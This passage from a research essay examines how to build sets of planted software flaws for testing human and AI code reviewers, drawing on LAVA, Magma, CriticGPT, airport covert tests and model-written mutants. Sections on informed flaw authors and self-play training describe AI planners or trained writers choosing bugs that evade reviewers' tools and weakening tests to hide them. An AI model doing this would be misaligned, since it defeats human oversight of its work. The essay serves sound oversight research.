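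FixReverter inserted nearly 8,000 flaws into ten programs this way. Five fuzzers triggered 219 flaws that cause a crash on their own and 221 combinations that cause a crash only together. No fuzzer found thousands of the others, but they can't all count as residual flaws. Static analysis overestimates what can happen in a program, so some of the removed checks were probably redundant. The inserted flaws also aren't strictly old flaws put back. Developers once made mistakes of this form, but most of the checks that FixReverter removes may have been there from the start.

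The tool-only results for all these sets are below.

| Flaw set | Tools | Flaws found | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAVA-M, 2016 | One fuzzer and one symbolic-execution tool | 41 of 2,265 | 2% |
| LAVA-M, 2018 | Angora | 1,572 of 2,265 | 69% |
| Inserted flaws in `file`, SQLite and tcpdump | Up to eight fuzzers | 155 of 204 | 76% |
| Real flaws in the same three programs | Up to eight fuzzers | 0 of 50 | 0% |
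| FixReverter | Five fuzzers | 219 of nearly 8,000 | under 3% |
| Magma, current version | Three fuzzers | 43 of 127 | 34% |

The running times and settings differ, so the table cannot rank the sets by difficulty. But it shows that tools can find some real flaws. Fuzzers triggered about a third of Magma's bugs in a day. So an experimenter who puts back real flaws still needs a tool-only run to find out which are residual.

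### Tools and people that read the code

LAVA was made for tools that run programs, and its flaws are a poor choice for reviewers who read code. The code it adds calls functions named `lava_set` and `lava_get` and compares the result with an arbitrary constant. A person or AI critic who has seen one such flaw could find the rest with a text search. The LAVA paper judges realism by where in a run the flaw takes effect and how much of the program's normal behaviour it preserves, not by whether the code looks like something a programmer would write.

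Flaws from reversed fixes are much better in this respect, because they consist of missing code. A missing null check looks like a programmer's ordinary oversight. But these flaws may have their own bias. FixReverter keeps only flaws for which static analysis can trace a value from the missing check to the point where it could do harm, and a reviewer's static analyzer may trace values in much the same way. If so, the set would make analyzers look better than they are, as LAVA-M did for Angora. Zhang, Patterson and colleagues tested only fuzzers on the set, so this is a guess.

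Experimenters have long tested analyzers on invented flaws too. Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues describe one such collection, Juliet, which contains 86,864 C and Java programs covering 118 types of weakness. The programs are short, and data takes a simple route through them. Flaws in large programs are harder for an analyzer to follow. When Hassler and colleagues read the alerts themselves, they found that the analyzers had in effect missed 89% of Magma's bugs. This suggests that human reviewers whose tools are analyzers would still have many real flaws to find themselves. It doesn't measure how much easier invented flaws are, because Hassler and colleagues didn't run the same analyzers on them.

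### Few flaws, most of them well known

The drawback of real flaws is that few are well documented. The LAVA paper cites an earlier collection of 14 carefully annotated flaws that took about six months to assemble. Magma has since grown to a more useful size. By Hassler and colleagues' stricter count, fuzzers and analyzers together missed between 57 and 69 of its 112 bugs. If reviewers caught 40% of 57 missed flaws, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 28% to 53%. That is precise enough to tell careful reviewers from careless ones, but not to detect a modest benefit from training.

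Real flaws are also a biased sample, because a collection of known flaws contains only those that somebody found. Bundt and colleagues point out that fuzzing now finds most bugs, and warn that a test on known bugs may therefore favour small improvements to the methods that found them. Academic fuzzers had originally found the real flaws in the study's versions of SQLite and `file`. Magma acknowledges that it may also be tilted towards bugs that fuzzers can find, because fuzzers were used to confirm that its ported bugs could be triggered. Real flaws can therefore suit the tools too well, as inserted ones can, but for a different reason.

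A set of real flaws can also become less useful after it is published. Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues expected developers to train their tools on any such set, which would soon make it stale. By September 2025, at least 45 papers had used Magma to test fuzzers and other tools, so many current fuzzers have presumably had some tuning against it. LAVA-M also became easy once it was widely available, but LAVA can produce a new set in hours or days, whereas a new set of real flaws takes months of work. FixReverter lies between the two, since it can produce new flaws with little work but only in three patterns.

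An AI critic may report a real flaw from memory because the flaw was in its training data, and the AI Cyber Challenge's organisers avoided copying old flaws for this reason. One possible check is to give the critic the repaired version as well. If it reports the old flaw there too, it is probably relying on memory rather than on the material it was given. Another check is to compare its detection rates on flaws published before and after its training data ends.

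Reviewers with internet access can find a flaw ported into a public program even more easily, by comparing the file with the published code. If the flaw was ported into the latest version, the only difference is the missing fix. Experimenters can prevent this by cutting off access, but then the reviewers lose tools they would have in practice. Private code avoids this problem and most of the problem of memory. A company that reviews AI-written code could put back flaws from its own history, which would probably also resemble what its reviewers see more closely than bugs in image and document libraries do. This works only if the company kept good records of its fixes and the critic's developer did not train on them.

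### Newly found flaws as a fresh supply

Flaws that people or AI systems have only recently found in well-tested software would avoid several of these problems. They are too new for most models to have memorised, the surrounding code has hardly changed since the fix, and the tools that ran on the software for years failed to find them. There are also many of them. Between Magma's updates in 2021 and 2025, the nine programs it covers accumulated 246 newly published vulnerabilities, or roughly 60 a year. If tools caught the same share of these as of the older Magma bugs, they would miss between 31 and 37 a year. This estimate assumes that every flaw could be put back with a working trigger, which is optimistic given what Riom and colleagues found.

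A flaw that once escaped a tool may still be easy to find, though. The GStreamer vulnerabilities survived years of fuzzing, but many of them may have been in code that the fuzzer never reached. A reviewing team that wrote one more harness could perhaps find such flaws in an afternoon. The next version of a fuzzer may also find flaws that one configuration missed, as happened with the real flaws in `file`.

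A flaw that an AI system found is a good test for reviewers who have only fuzzers and analyzers. The 25 unplanted bugs from the AI Cyber Challenge's final would be candidates. Such a flaw is a weaker test for reviewers who have the same AI system, because that system has already found it. Their AI critic may still miss it, since the system may have needed many attempts and the chance to run the program, while a critic in a review might read the code once. A tool-only run with the reviewers' own critic would show whether it misses each flaw.

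Experimenters shouldn't use a real flaw until the software's developers have fixed it, but once the fix is public, the flaw starts to appear in training data and tools' rules. A set built on fresh flaws therefore has to be replaced regularly, and each replacement changes the difficulty. To compare reviewers from one year to the next, experimenters would have to run the old tools on the new flaws or keep some earlier flaws unpublished. Keeping flaws unpublished is hardly possible for public software, because the fix itself reveals them.

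## The case for flaw authors who know the tools and test against them

The developers whose bugs ended up in Magma weren't trying to get anything past a reviewer, so today's tools miss some of those bugs only by accident. People who favour informed authors argue that a capable planner would probably know how people check its work, and if it wanted a flaw to survive, it would choose one that the reviewers' tools miss. Flaws written without knowledge of the tools include many that such a planner would never submit, so a test that uses them overstates how many of the planner's flaws reviewers would catch.

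A planner wouldn't need secret information for this. Many analyzers and fuzzers are public, and a system that writes code inside a company's repository can often see which checks the company runs, or run them itself. Sometimes the writer and the checker are nearly the same system. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) explains that OpenAI's automatic code reviewer and its coding system are the same underlying model with different tasks. The researchers watch for signs that the model is learning to game or avoid its own checks, but they have no clean way to measure this.

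The argument also doesn't depend on the planner wanting to deceive anyone. If developers train a system on reviewers' ratings, it is penalised only for the flaws reviewers catch, so training may favour flaws they miss. McAleese and colleagues gave a similar danger as a reason for building their critic. Flaws written to get past the tools roughly imitate those that such training might leave behind. The argument is weak for ordinary slips, which neither a planner nor training has selected for being hard to catch.

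### What the author knows

Authors can know more or less about the review, and the same detection rate supports different conclusions depending on how much they knew.

If the flaw authors know nothing about the tools, the rate at which reviewers catch flaws measures how they do when nobody adapts to the tools. It is almost no evidence of how they would do against a planner that does adapt.

Authors who know only the names of the tools can read the documentation and guess what each tool covers. A low detection rate on their flaws is a bad result, because anyone with the same public information could evade detection as often. A high rate is harder to interpret, since the authors may have guessed wrong. Documentation describes what an analyzer is meant to find, which can differ from what it finds in practice, and no manual lists what an AI critic will miss.

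Authors who can run the tools can drop or revise any draft flaw that the tools catch, so the tools contribute little to the final detection rate, which mostly reflects the reviewers. A high rate on these flaws supports the claim that reviewers catch flaws their tools miss. Authors learn more about what the tools miss if they see a full list of warnings rather than a plain yes or no, and if they can run the tools three hundred times rather than three.

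Flaw authors who have also seen what the reviewers caught earlier can adapt to the reviewers as well as the tools. Only flaws written with this knowledge test whether human judgement holds up against someone who has studied it. This approach requires an earlier round of reviews to learn from, and the result applies more to those reviewers than to others.

A planner that knows at least as much as the flaw authors and uses that knowledge at least as well should get at least as many flaws past reviewers. The detection rate at each level is therefore at best an upper bound on the detection rate against such a planner.

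An experimenter can also compare levels by randomly assigning authors to work with or without the tools. If reviewers catch 70% of the flaws written without the tools and 65% of those written with them, their success hardly depends on authors being ignorant of the tools. If they catch only 30% of the flaws written with the tools, it depends heavily on that ignorance, and the 70% figure would be a poor guide to how well they would catch flaws from a planner that could run the tools. Random assignment is better than asking the same people to write both kinds, because authors improve with practice and can't forget what the tools have shown them.

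### How OpenAI's contractors planted bugs

McAleese and colleagues planted bugs mainly to train a critic, and also to test it. They had tried training on unmodified ChatGPT answers, but many of those contained no serious bug. Contractors who compared two critiques of such an answer could struggle to verify an obscure claim or notice what both critiques had missed, and style swayed their preferences. A planted bug gave the contractors something definite to check. They agreed more often about whether a critique had caught a known bug than about whether it was comprehensive or contained trivial complaints.

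The contractors worked on answers that were at least half Python code. In one example of an inserted bug, a function that should create several separate lists instead creates several references to a single list, so a change to one appears in all of them. If a critic caught a bug in all three samples, the contractor was to make a trickier one. The same contractor then compared three critiques written by models with a fourth based on the contractor's own description of the bug.

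The work lasted several months. The token counts that McAleese and colleagues give for the training data imply about 7,300 altered answers averaging about 400 tokens, so informed authors can produce thousands of flaws if the programs are short. The team did not strictly enforce the rule about misses. They also replaced the contractors' critic twice, so contractors wrote many bugs against ChatGPT and many others against an early version of CriticGPT, the critic that the team was training.

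### How much the rule filtered out

Even with strict enforcement, the rule would have been weak. Let *p* be the probability that the critic catches a particular flaw in one sample. If the samples are independent, the critic catches it in all three with probability p³, so the flaw passes with probability

1 − p³

A flaw that the critic catches 90% of the time passes 27% of the time, and one it catches 50% of the time passes 87.5% of the time. The table compares this rule with two stricter ones.

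| Chance of a catch in one sample (p) | Passes if missed at least once in three | Passes if missed at least twice | Passes if missed all three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 27.1% | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 87.5% | 50.0% | 12.5% |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 97.2% | 72.9% |

How much a rule changes the set depends on the drafts. Suppose authors write drafts with every value of p from 0 to 1 equally common, so that the critic catches 50% of them on average. Three quarters of the drafts would pass OpenAI's rule, and the critic would still catch 40% of those. If the critic had to miss at least twice, half of the drafts would pass and it would catch 30% of them. If it had to miss every time, a quarter would pass and it would catch 20% of them. The stricter rules would take more work, since authors would have to write more drafts for each one that passes.

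Any of these rules is weaker if authors can resubmit a flaw. An author who submits the same flaw with p = 0.9 up to five times has a 79% chance of getting it past OpenAI's rule, even though the flaw is no harder to find. To prevent this, the experimenter has to limit the attempts for each flaw and record all of them.

Passing the filter also doesn't prove that a flaw is residual. Under the strictest rule, one in eight flaws with p = 0.5 will pass, and the critic will catch half of those on its next read. Some flaws pass the author's check because the critic missed them by chance, so the experimenter needs a separate tool-only run with fresh samples to measure what the tools contribute.

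### What the critics and the contractors caught

The rule selected bugs that a critic, rather than a person, had missed. This should have narrowed any lead the critics had over the contractors, yet both ChatGPT and CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than the contractors. Training on the same kind of bug gave CriticGPT an advantage that ChatGPT lacked. The rule's bias against the critics makes their lead more convincing, at least over contractors like these. McAleese and colleagues attribute the contractors' lower rate mainly to their shorter reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge of particular Python libraries, and lastly to the difficulty of some of the bugs.

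The result would mean less if the critics could recognise a planted bug by some trace of the editing. To test this, the team trained classifiers to tell altered code from good code. Small models struggled and accuracy rose smoothly with model size, so the editing left no obvious trace. This doesn't show whether the larger models found the bugs or noticed the editing. But the critics didn't seem to need whatever the classifiers relied on. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the bug about 54% of the time.

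McAleese and colleagues compared the inserted bugs with a second set, which ChatGPT had made itself and a contractor had caught during ordinary rating work. These natural bugs were less severe and easier for people to find. Contractors preferred a model's critique to a person's more than 80% of the time on the inserted bugs, and they preferred CriticGPT's critique 63% of the time on the natural ones. An institution that relied on the inserted bugs alone would expect the critic to improve on its reviewers by much more than it did on the natural bugs.

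The second set isn't a representative sample of natural errors, though, because it contains only errors that somebody had already noticed. The team also ran CriticGPT on answers that a contractor had rated flawless, most of which weren't code. When CriticGPT raised a problem, contractors agreed in 24% of cases that it was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second contractor rated answers from the flawless group without a critic, the rating fell that far in 6% of cases. These figures cover different selections of answers, but they suggest that people overlook a fair number of natural errors, all of which the second set leaves out. So the inserted bugs are probably harder for people to catch than natural errors as a whole, and the detected ones are probably easier.

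Another experiment in the same study produced hard flaws without informed authors. The team sampled many ChatGPT solutions to competitive programming problems and paired solutions that passed all the tests with solutions that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct solution in each pair and could not run the code. They did badly on the hardest problems, and critiques from an early critic did not help significantly. Nobody had designed these errors to escape a critic, so sampling can produce some hard flaws, at least where tests can identify the wrong answers.

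### From the critic to a deployed reviewer

OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (June 2024) announced that the company was starting to use critics like CriticGPT in the rating work that trains its models. Its main figure was that people with CriticGPT's help outperformed people without it 60% of the time. This matches the result on the natural bugs, the right set for a claim about everyday rating. OpenAI also acknowledged that the answers were short and that the work covered only errors a reviewer could point to in one place.

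Eighteen months later, Trębacz and her colleagues wrote that CriticGPT, which she had worked on, had not been suitable for deployment. Their new reviewer could look through a whole repository and run code. In their tests, this helped it catch more critical issues while raising fewer false alarms. They also let it miss slightly more issues to reduce false alarms further, because developers ignore a reviewer that wastes their time. By October 2025, it was handling more than 100,000 code changes a day from outside OpenAI. Inside OpenAI, developers changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. This suggests that the comments are useful, but it doesn't measure how many flaws the reviewer misses.

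To estimate that, Trębacz and colleagues used real issues that an earlier reviewer model had raised and people had confirmed. This set includes only issues that a model had found, whereas contractors in the 2024 study kept a bug only if a model sometimes missed it. The newer set therefore leaves out anything the earlier model missed, and a related model will probably find much of what its predecessor found, so the rates are likely too high as estimates for all the flaws in OpenAI's code. Comparisons within the set are more informative. The reviewer found a larger share of the known issues in human-written code than in code by OpenAI's coding system, and its results fell faster on the system's code when it had less computation.

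### The handicap for the tool that authors tested against

Flaws written against one tool put that tool at a disadvantage in any comparison. In the extreme case, authors discard every flaw the tool catches, and the tool scores zero however good it is.

Actual filters have a milder effect that is easy to measure. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) used 18 language models in turn to remove easy items from four collections of test questions, then scored all 18 on what was left. With the strongest filter, no model scored above 45% on a task where most had scored between 80% and 90%. When a filter used the same pretrained model as the one under test, the tested model almost always dropped several places in the ranking and never rose. The order of the other models also changed with the choice of filter.

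These were small models by current standards, and a program did the filtering. Phang and colleagues had much less data on flaws that people write against a model, with only two collections. In one of these, the model the writers worked against scored well below chance in two rounds, while most others scored about chance. A model would be expected to score below chance if writers keep items because that model gets them wrong.

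*M-GATE*, a test of how well language models judge grammar, provides better evidence on human authors (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026). Three linguists in each of 30 languages wrote sentences meant to trick models into misjudging their grammaticality. A web application ran each draft through five models and showed the linguist which ones it had fooled. A sentence qualified if it fooled at least two. The researchers left the strongest models out of the five so that the sentences wouldn't depend too closely on the particular weaknesses of the models whose scores mattered most.

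The panel models still ended up near the bottom of the ranking. To measure the bias, Burkert and colleagues rescored every model on the sentences whose selection hadn't depended on a given developer's panel model. On their scale, 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the best model in the benchmark reached only 0.36. In the rescoring, Meta's models gained 0.11 relative to the rest, and DeepSeek's and xAI's gained 0.07 each. Google's and OpenAI's models, which led the ranking, changed by 0.02 or less, even though each company had a model on the panel.

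The handicap extended to two newer xAI models, which did worse on sentences selected with an older xAI model although no linguist had tested against the newer ones. This partly answers the complaint that such a set goes out of date when the tool changes, but it also means that an experimenter can't remove the bias from a comparison just by upgrading the critic. Authors can spread the handicap by writing equal numbers of flaws against each tool in the comparison, or by using a panel as the linguists did. Phang and colleagues recommend evaluating a wide range of models and not measuring a set's difficulty with the model that helped to select it.

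The handicap does no harm if the aim is to find out what people add to a particular critic, because the experimenter then wants flaws that this critic misses. It also does less harm when comparing groups of reviewers who all have the same tools.

### Disputed flaws and unnatural ones

A tool may miss a planted flaw because it isn't really a flaw. In two of the datasets that Phang and colleagues filtered, five people had judged each item, and stronger filters left more items on which the judges had disagreed. The researchers couldn't tell whether each of these items was hard, ambiguous or mislabelled. Similarly, an author testing flaws against a critic may find that the easiest way to get something past it is to plant something debatable. If a reviewer then accepts the work, the experiment counts this as a failure even though the reviewer may have been right.

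Payment can make this worse. The linguists earned money only for sentences that fooled the panel, which gave them a reason to submit doubtful ones. The researchers therefore had the two other linguists for each language check every sentence, and excluded any that either one objected to. About one in six failed. The checkers saw the sentence and the author's explanation but not which models it had fooled, so those results couldn't influence their judgement.

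Even undisputed flaws may be unlike natural ones. McAleese and colleagues say that their inserted bugs differ considerably from the errors that language models make on their own, and they suggest training models to insert bugs instead. Relative to ChatGPT, the critic they trained did better on inserted bugs than on natural ones, because it had learned to ignore many kinds of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. If an institution trains and tests its critic on flaws from the same authors, the test won't reveal this weakness unless it also includes some natural errors.

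The case for informed authors still holds despite this objection, since a planner that selects its flaws wouldn't produce a natural mix either. But nobody knows whether it would select the same flaws as a contractor with five years of Python experience. A low detection rate shows that the reviewers have a weakness, but a high rate is weaker evidence that they have none, because the authors may not have been skilled enough to find one.

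### Covert tests at airports

The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) has long faced a similar problem. Its undercover testers try to get weapons and simulated bombs past airport screeners, who have X-ray machines, body scanners and other tools. *Aviation Security* (2019), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how well these tests measure detection.

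In one TSA programme, airport staff ran most of the tests, and teams from headquarters ran others with the same scenarios to check the results. GAO analysed about 12,000 tests from the 2017 fiscal year and 3,600 from the first half of 2018. In each of three half-year periods, checkpoint screeners caught a larger share of the test items in the airport-run tests than in those run from headquarters, and the gap exceeded TSA's limit. For checked baggage, the gap was within the limit. The rates are classified, so the size of the gap isn't public.

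The airport staff seem to have made their tests easy to recognise. At one airport, the official in charge stood at the checkpoint during a test. At another, a screener told the auditors that colleagues often recognised a test because the same bag was used every time. Results agreed better for checked baggage, which fits this explanation, since those screeners have less chance to see who is nearby. About 80 airport teams also bought some of the materials and assembled the items themselves, which made some easier to detect than others. GAO did not separate these causes. In experiments with planted flaws, reviewers who are familiar with an author's habits could recognise the flaws in the same way.

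The airport programme also shows a risk of choosing flaws based on what reviewers caught in the past. Its managers chose scenarios largely by their own judgement of which procedures screeners often overlooked, and they drew on earlier test results. GAO objected that this gave too little weight to likely attacks. TSA's 2016 risk assessment described 20 attack scenarios involving expedited screening lanes, but only one of the 30 scenarios planned for 2017 tested such a lane. A second TSA office began with intelligence about current threats and considered only attacks that would cost lives. Experimenters could similarly decide first which kinds of failure matter and how many flaws of each kind they need, and then let authors look for versions that the tools miss.

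### Rules for the authors

Before anyone writes a flaw, the experimenter should decide which tools the authors may run, in which versions and settings, how many samples they get, and how many misses a flaw needs to qualify. The second TSA office decides in advance which results it will discard, so that nobody can drop inconvenient ones later. For example, it discards a result if the screener has seen the same item in an earlier test. An experiment with code or plans could similarly exclude a reviewer who has already seen the flaw or heard about it from a colleague.

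Someone other than the author, who doesn't know which tools missed the flaw, should confirm that each flaw is real. For code, the author can supply an input or a test that makes the flaw appear. Flaws in plans are harder to confirm, and two independent readers may be the best check. Payment should depend on this confirmation as well as on the tools missing the flaw, or authors will have a reason to submit doubtful flaws.

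The set also needs variety. The linguists could use any one error in at most two of their sentences, so a successful trick couldn't fill the collection. A similar limit would keep reviewers from learning an author's favourite flaw after a few examples. Using several authors also helps, as does testing for traces of editing, as OpenAI did.

Flaw authors should also produce sound work that the tools wrongly flag. The linguists wrote correct sentences too, which make up half of the final test. In most languages, they found it harder to fool the models with correct sentences than with faulty ones. Such items show whether reviewers with tools can overrule a mistaken warning or anchor on it. Without sound items, a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect detection rate.

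## The case for flaws written by models

Experts wrote most of the AI Cyber Challenge's flaws by hand, and OpenAI's contractors spent months writing theirs. A language model can draft flaws with far less human work. Models also write much of the code that people now review, so a model's flaws should match the style of the code around them. McAleese and colleagues suggested having models insert the bugs for this reason. An experimenter can also have a stronger model write the flaws and see whether reviewers catch fewer of them. *CyberDual* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents reviewing code caught 85% to 91% of 1,088 valid model-written flaws, and that the rate varied greatly with the setting.

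Experimenters can ask a model for deliberate flaws, collect the mistakes it makes during an honest task, or train it to write flaws that another model struggles to find or repair. The choice affects how natural the flaws are, how much they cost to produce, and how they may bias an AI critic's results.

### Asking for a deliberate flaw

Most of the evidence on deliberate flaws comes from mutation testing, which programmers use to check their tests. A mutant is a copy of a program with a small fault added on purpose. If every test still passes on the mutant, the tests have a gap. Traditional tools make mutants by fixed rules, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus sign.

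*A Comprehensive Study on Large Language Models for Mutation Testing* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared rule-based tools with language models on 851 real Java bugs. The researchers generated more than 701,400 mutants and checked whether the tests that expose each real bug also detect the mutants. With the researchers' own prompt, DeepSeek-V3's mutants matched 91.1% of the real bugs by this measure. Two rule-based tools, Major and PIT, matched 66.9% and 40.1%. The models' mutants were also more varied. The best models introduced 49 kinds of syntax element that were not in the original code, while Major introduced two. But more of the models' mutants were unusable. Only 76.4% of GPT-4o's compiled, compared with 97.6% of Major's.

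The 91.1% is a percentage of bugs, and a bug can be matched even if many of the mutants are nothing like it. When the researchers counted mutants instead, 52% of the best method's mutants were coupled with a real bug.

Much of the same group later tried to make the mutants more realistic. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation*, describe SMART, which shows the writer similar cases from a collection of 130,000 past bugs. They also trained the writer on 13,760 mutants that had matched real bugs. In one example, the writer saw an old bug that confused rows with columns and then made a chart program count columns where it should count rows. To measure how closely a mutant resembles a real bug, the researchers compared F<sub>m</sub>, the set of tests that fail on the mutant, with F<sub>b</sub>, the set that fail on the bug:

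similarity = |F<sub>m</sub> ∩ F<sub>b</sub>| / √(|F<sub>m</sub>| × |F<sub>b</sub>|)

If the mutant fails nine tests, the bug fails four, and three of these are the same, the similarity is 3/√(9 × 4), or 0.5. On 1,991 Java bugs, SMART raised the average similarity from 0.26 to 0.38 and the share of matched bugs from 57.9% to 92.6%. The prompt that produced the 57.9% had reached 91.1% with DeepSeek-V3 in the other study, but here it was used with mostly much smaller models and partly different bugs, so the two studies' rates aren't comparable. Even with an average similarity of 0.38, the typical mutant is rather unlike the bug.

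All these measures compare which tests fail. Two flaws can cause the same tests to fail even if a reader would spot one at once and miss the other, so the results don't show whether a model's flaws are as hard for reviewers to detect as real ones.

Meta has used deliberate flaws on a large scale to generate tests for its own products. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes how Llama 3.1 wrote bugs resembling past privacy faults in 10,795 classes, or units of code, from apps such as WhatsApp and Instagram. In about two months, the model wrote 31,677 mutants, which are versions of the code with a planted bug. Of these, 9,095 compiled and passed all the existing tests. In a second step, the model classified 4,660 of them as behaving differently from the original. The system then produced 571 new tests that pass on the original code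 and fail on a mutant, or about one for every eight of those 4,660 mutants.

Requiring flaws to pass the existing tests is useful for an oversight experiment because it removes flaws that a reviewer could find just by running those tests. The model was less reliable at writing the kind of flaw requested. Engineers rated 175 of the new tests and considered only 36% possibly or definitely related to privacy. Some of this mismatch may have come from the step that wrote the tests, but an experimenter who needs 50 privacy flaws should check that the model's flaws do involve privacy.

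Experimenters can also show the tests to the model that writes the flaws. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) describes this approach and counts a mutant as subtler if it fails fewer tests. Models that saw the tests used substantially fewer tokens, the units of text that models process, per verified fault than models that didn't. Rule-based tools still needed the fewest resources overall. As with similarity, a mutant that is subtle by this measure may not be subtle to readers.

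### Collecting mistakes from honest work

A model that has to invent a bug may produce something no programmer would write by accident. In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) compared deliberate and accidental bugs from the same model, Claude Sonnet 4, working as an agent in 128 Python projects. They got the deliberate bugs by telling the agent to introduce one. To get accidental bugs, they told it to think of a new feature and add it without disturbing anything else, and kept the result as a bug whenever the feature broke an existing test.

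They then gave three models a description of each bug and asked them to repair it. For comparison, they included two earlier collections of bugs. R2E-Gym consists of reversed real code changes, and SWE-smith contains bugs made by rules and by models. The table gives the share of repairs that succeeded.

| Model making the repair | R2E-Gym | SWE-smith | Deliberate bugs | Accidental bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
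| Claude Sonnet 4 | 63.5% | 65.9% | 54.6% | 41.4% |
| GPT-5 | 68.7% | 77.5% | 67.8% | 53.4% |
| GPT-4o | 32.8% | 29.4% | 13.4% | 18.5% |

The two stronger models had more trouble with the accidental bugs, while GPT-4o had more trouble with the deliberate ones. The size of the changes may explain much of the difference. Changes with accidental bugs touched 4.2 files and added a net 416 lines on average, compared with 1.3 files and 12 lines for the deliberate ones. A model repairing an accidental bug therefore had far more new code to search, so we can't tell how hard the mistakes themselves were. An experimenter could separate the effect of size from the difficulty of the mistakes by planting deliberate bugs in equally large changes.

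Sonwane and colleagues also had a model sort the bugs by type. The accidental ones were spread fairly evenly over the types, much like bugs in human-written code. Most of the deliberate ones were errors in tracking a program's state or cases where one part of a program unintentionally changed data that another part was using. But the instructions for deliberate bugs had suggested these kinds of faults, so the narrow range may come from the prompt more than from the intention. The researchers' other evidence is that training a model on the accidental bugs raised its score on 500 real repair tasks from 49.9% to 51.9%, while training on the deliberate bugs brought no gain. This is weak evidence, because two points is only about ten tasks.

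For an oversight experiment, the main weakness of this set is that every bug in it fails an existing test. If reviewers can run the tests, the tools catch every bug, and *a* in the earlier formula is 1. The experimenter could withhold the failing tests, but the set would still contain only mistakes that somebody had already thought to test for. Reviewers are most needed for mistakes that pass every test, and this method never collects those. Also, when a change broke nothing, the researchers had the agent keep changing the code until a test failed, so some of the bugs are not entirely accidental.

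An experimenter can catch more of the quiet mistakes by running a second set of tests that the agent never sees. The OpenAI study collected its competitive programming errors in a similar way, by using tests to pick out wrong solutions. People could also search the agent's work for mistakes, but nobody would know how many they had missed.

The supply of accidental flaws may also shrink. Sonwane and colleagues expect better models to eventually add features without breaking the tests, and suggest collecting mistakes from weaker models instead. That would keep the set large, but the mistakes would no longer come from the systems people want to oversee. Using harder tasks is probably better, although each usable mistake would take more attempts.

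### Training a writer against a finder

A model trained to write flaws learns from how well another model handles them. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes training one model with 32 billion parameters in two roles. As the writer, it explored a software project, worked out how to run the tests, introduced a bug and removed or weakened tests that would reveal it. As the solver, it received the missing tests and had to repair the code so that they passed.

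The writer's reward depended on *s*, the share of eight attempts in which the solver succeeded. An invalid bug earned −1. A bug that the solver always or never repaired earned −α, with α set to 0.8. Any other bug earned

1 − (1 + α)s

so the writer did best with bugs that were hard but not impossible. We can work out how hard. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the solver makes G attempts, the expected reward for a valid bug is

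R(p) = 1 − (1 + α)(p + (1 − p)<sup>G</sup>)

The last term is the penalty for a bug that nobody repairs. The reward is highest where G(1 − p)<sup>G−1</sup> = 1. For eight attempts, this gives p ≈ 0.26, close to the researchers' estimate of about 0.2. With 64 attempts, p would be about 0.06, because more attempts make it easier to distinguish a very hard bug from an impossible one.

If an experimenter used the same reward with an AI critic as the finder, a successful writer would push the critic's catch rate towards 26%, however good the critic was. Such flaws handicap the critic, as informed authors' flaws do, so they are more useful for testing people, or a critic that was not used to train the writer.

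The trained model repaired 10.4 percentage points more of the real bugs in one benchmark and 7.8 points more in a harder one. Throughout training, it also did better than the same model trained on problem descriptions and tests that people had written or selected. But the contest between writer and solver contributed little to these gains. When Wei and colleagues rewarded the writer only for valid bugs and ignored how the solver did, the results were almost as good. They suspect that the writer could learn too little about what makes a bug hard from a single noisy success rate. They measured how well the model repaired bugs but not how hard its own bugs were, so we don't know whether the contest produced harder bugs.

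The instructions to the writer had a clearer effect. When simply asked for a bug, the model mostly made trivial one-line changes. It learned more when it had to remove blocks of code, and most when it could also bring back old code from the project's history and adjust it to run. This last method resembles putting back real flaws, but because a model adapts the old code, it might restore some of the Magma vulnerabilities that automatic reversal couldn't. Flaws made by removing blocks are less suitable for experiments with reviewers, since anyone who sees a list of the changes will notice the missing code.

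Wei and colleagues also turned the solver's failed repairs into new bugs. These bugs are unintentional, because they come from attempts to fix the code, and the failed tests show that something is still wrong. Failed repairs may be a good source of natural flaws for other experiments.

A trained writer can earn its reward without writing anything useful. Wei and colleagues point out that a writer that controls the tests could produce any success rate by making them fail at random. It could also settle on one narrow kind of bug and adjust only the difficulty. They recommend using large and varied collections of real code, and not letting the writer drift far from its initial instructions. An experimenter should also compare flaws from early and late in training to see whether they have become less varied.

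Training a model to write flaws takes much more computing power than asking one to. A standard training run used 512 high-end graphics processors. Training also produces a model that is practised at introducing bugs and hiding them from tests, which the researchers acknowledge as a risk. A model trained to write flaws for an oversight experiment should therefore not do real work for the institution afterwards.

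*Test vs Mutant* (2026) divides the roles differently. One agent writes mutants and another writes tests to catch them, and the two take turns. The resulting tests did better on real defects than tests from earlier methods. Like the Meta work, this is evidence that the exchange improves the finder, but it doesn't show how hard the flaws would be for human reviewers.

### Proving that a flaw is real

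Drafting flaws with a model takes little effort, so most of the work is in checking them. The experimenter should be able to prove that each planted flaw is real and that it matters.

A model's own account of what it changed isn't enough to show that it introduced a flaw. Foster and colleagues examined by hand 381 mutants that had compiled and passed the existing tests, and found that 137 (36%) behaved exactly like the original. In 93 of those, the model had only added a comment, for example one announcing a bug that wasn't there. If an experimenter planted 100 such drafts without checking them, about 64 would contain real flaws. Reviewers who caught 70% of those and rightly accepted the other 36 drafts would get a detection rate of 45%.

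For code, the best proof that a flaw is real is an input or a test on which the original version gives the right result and the flawed version doesn't. No program can decide in every case whether two versions behave alike, and failing to find such an input leaves it unclear whether a draft contains a flaw. Drafts without proof should therefore stay out of the set, although this will remove some of the subtlest real flaws.

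A model can do the first sorting of mutants. Meta's model initially detected only 47% of the mutants that had no effect. After a simple program removed the added comments and discarded exact copies, the combined check detected 96%, and 95% of the mutants it rejected did have no effect.

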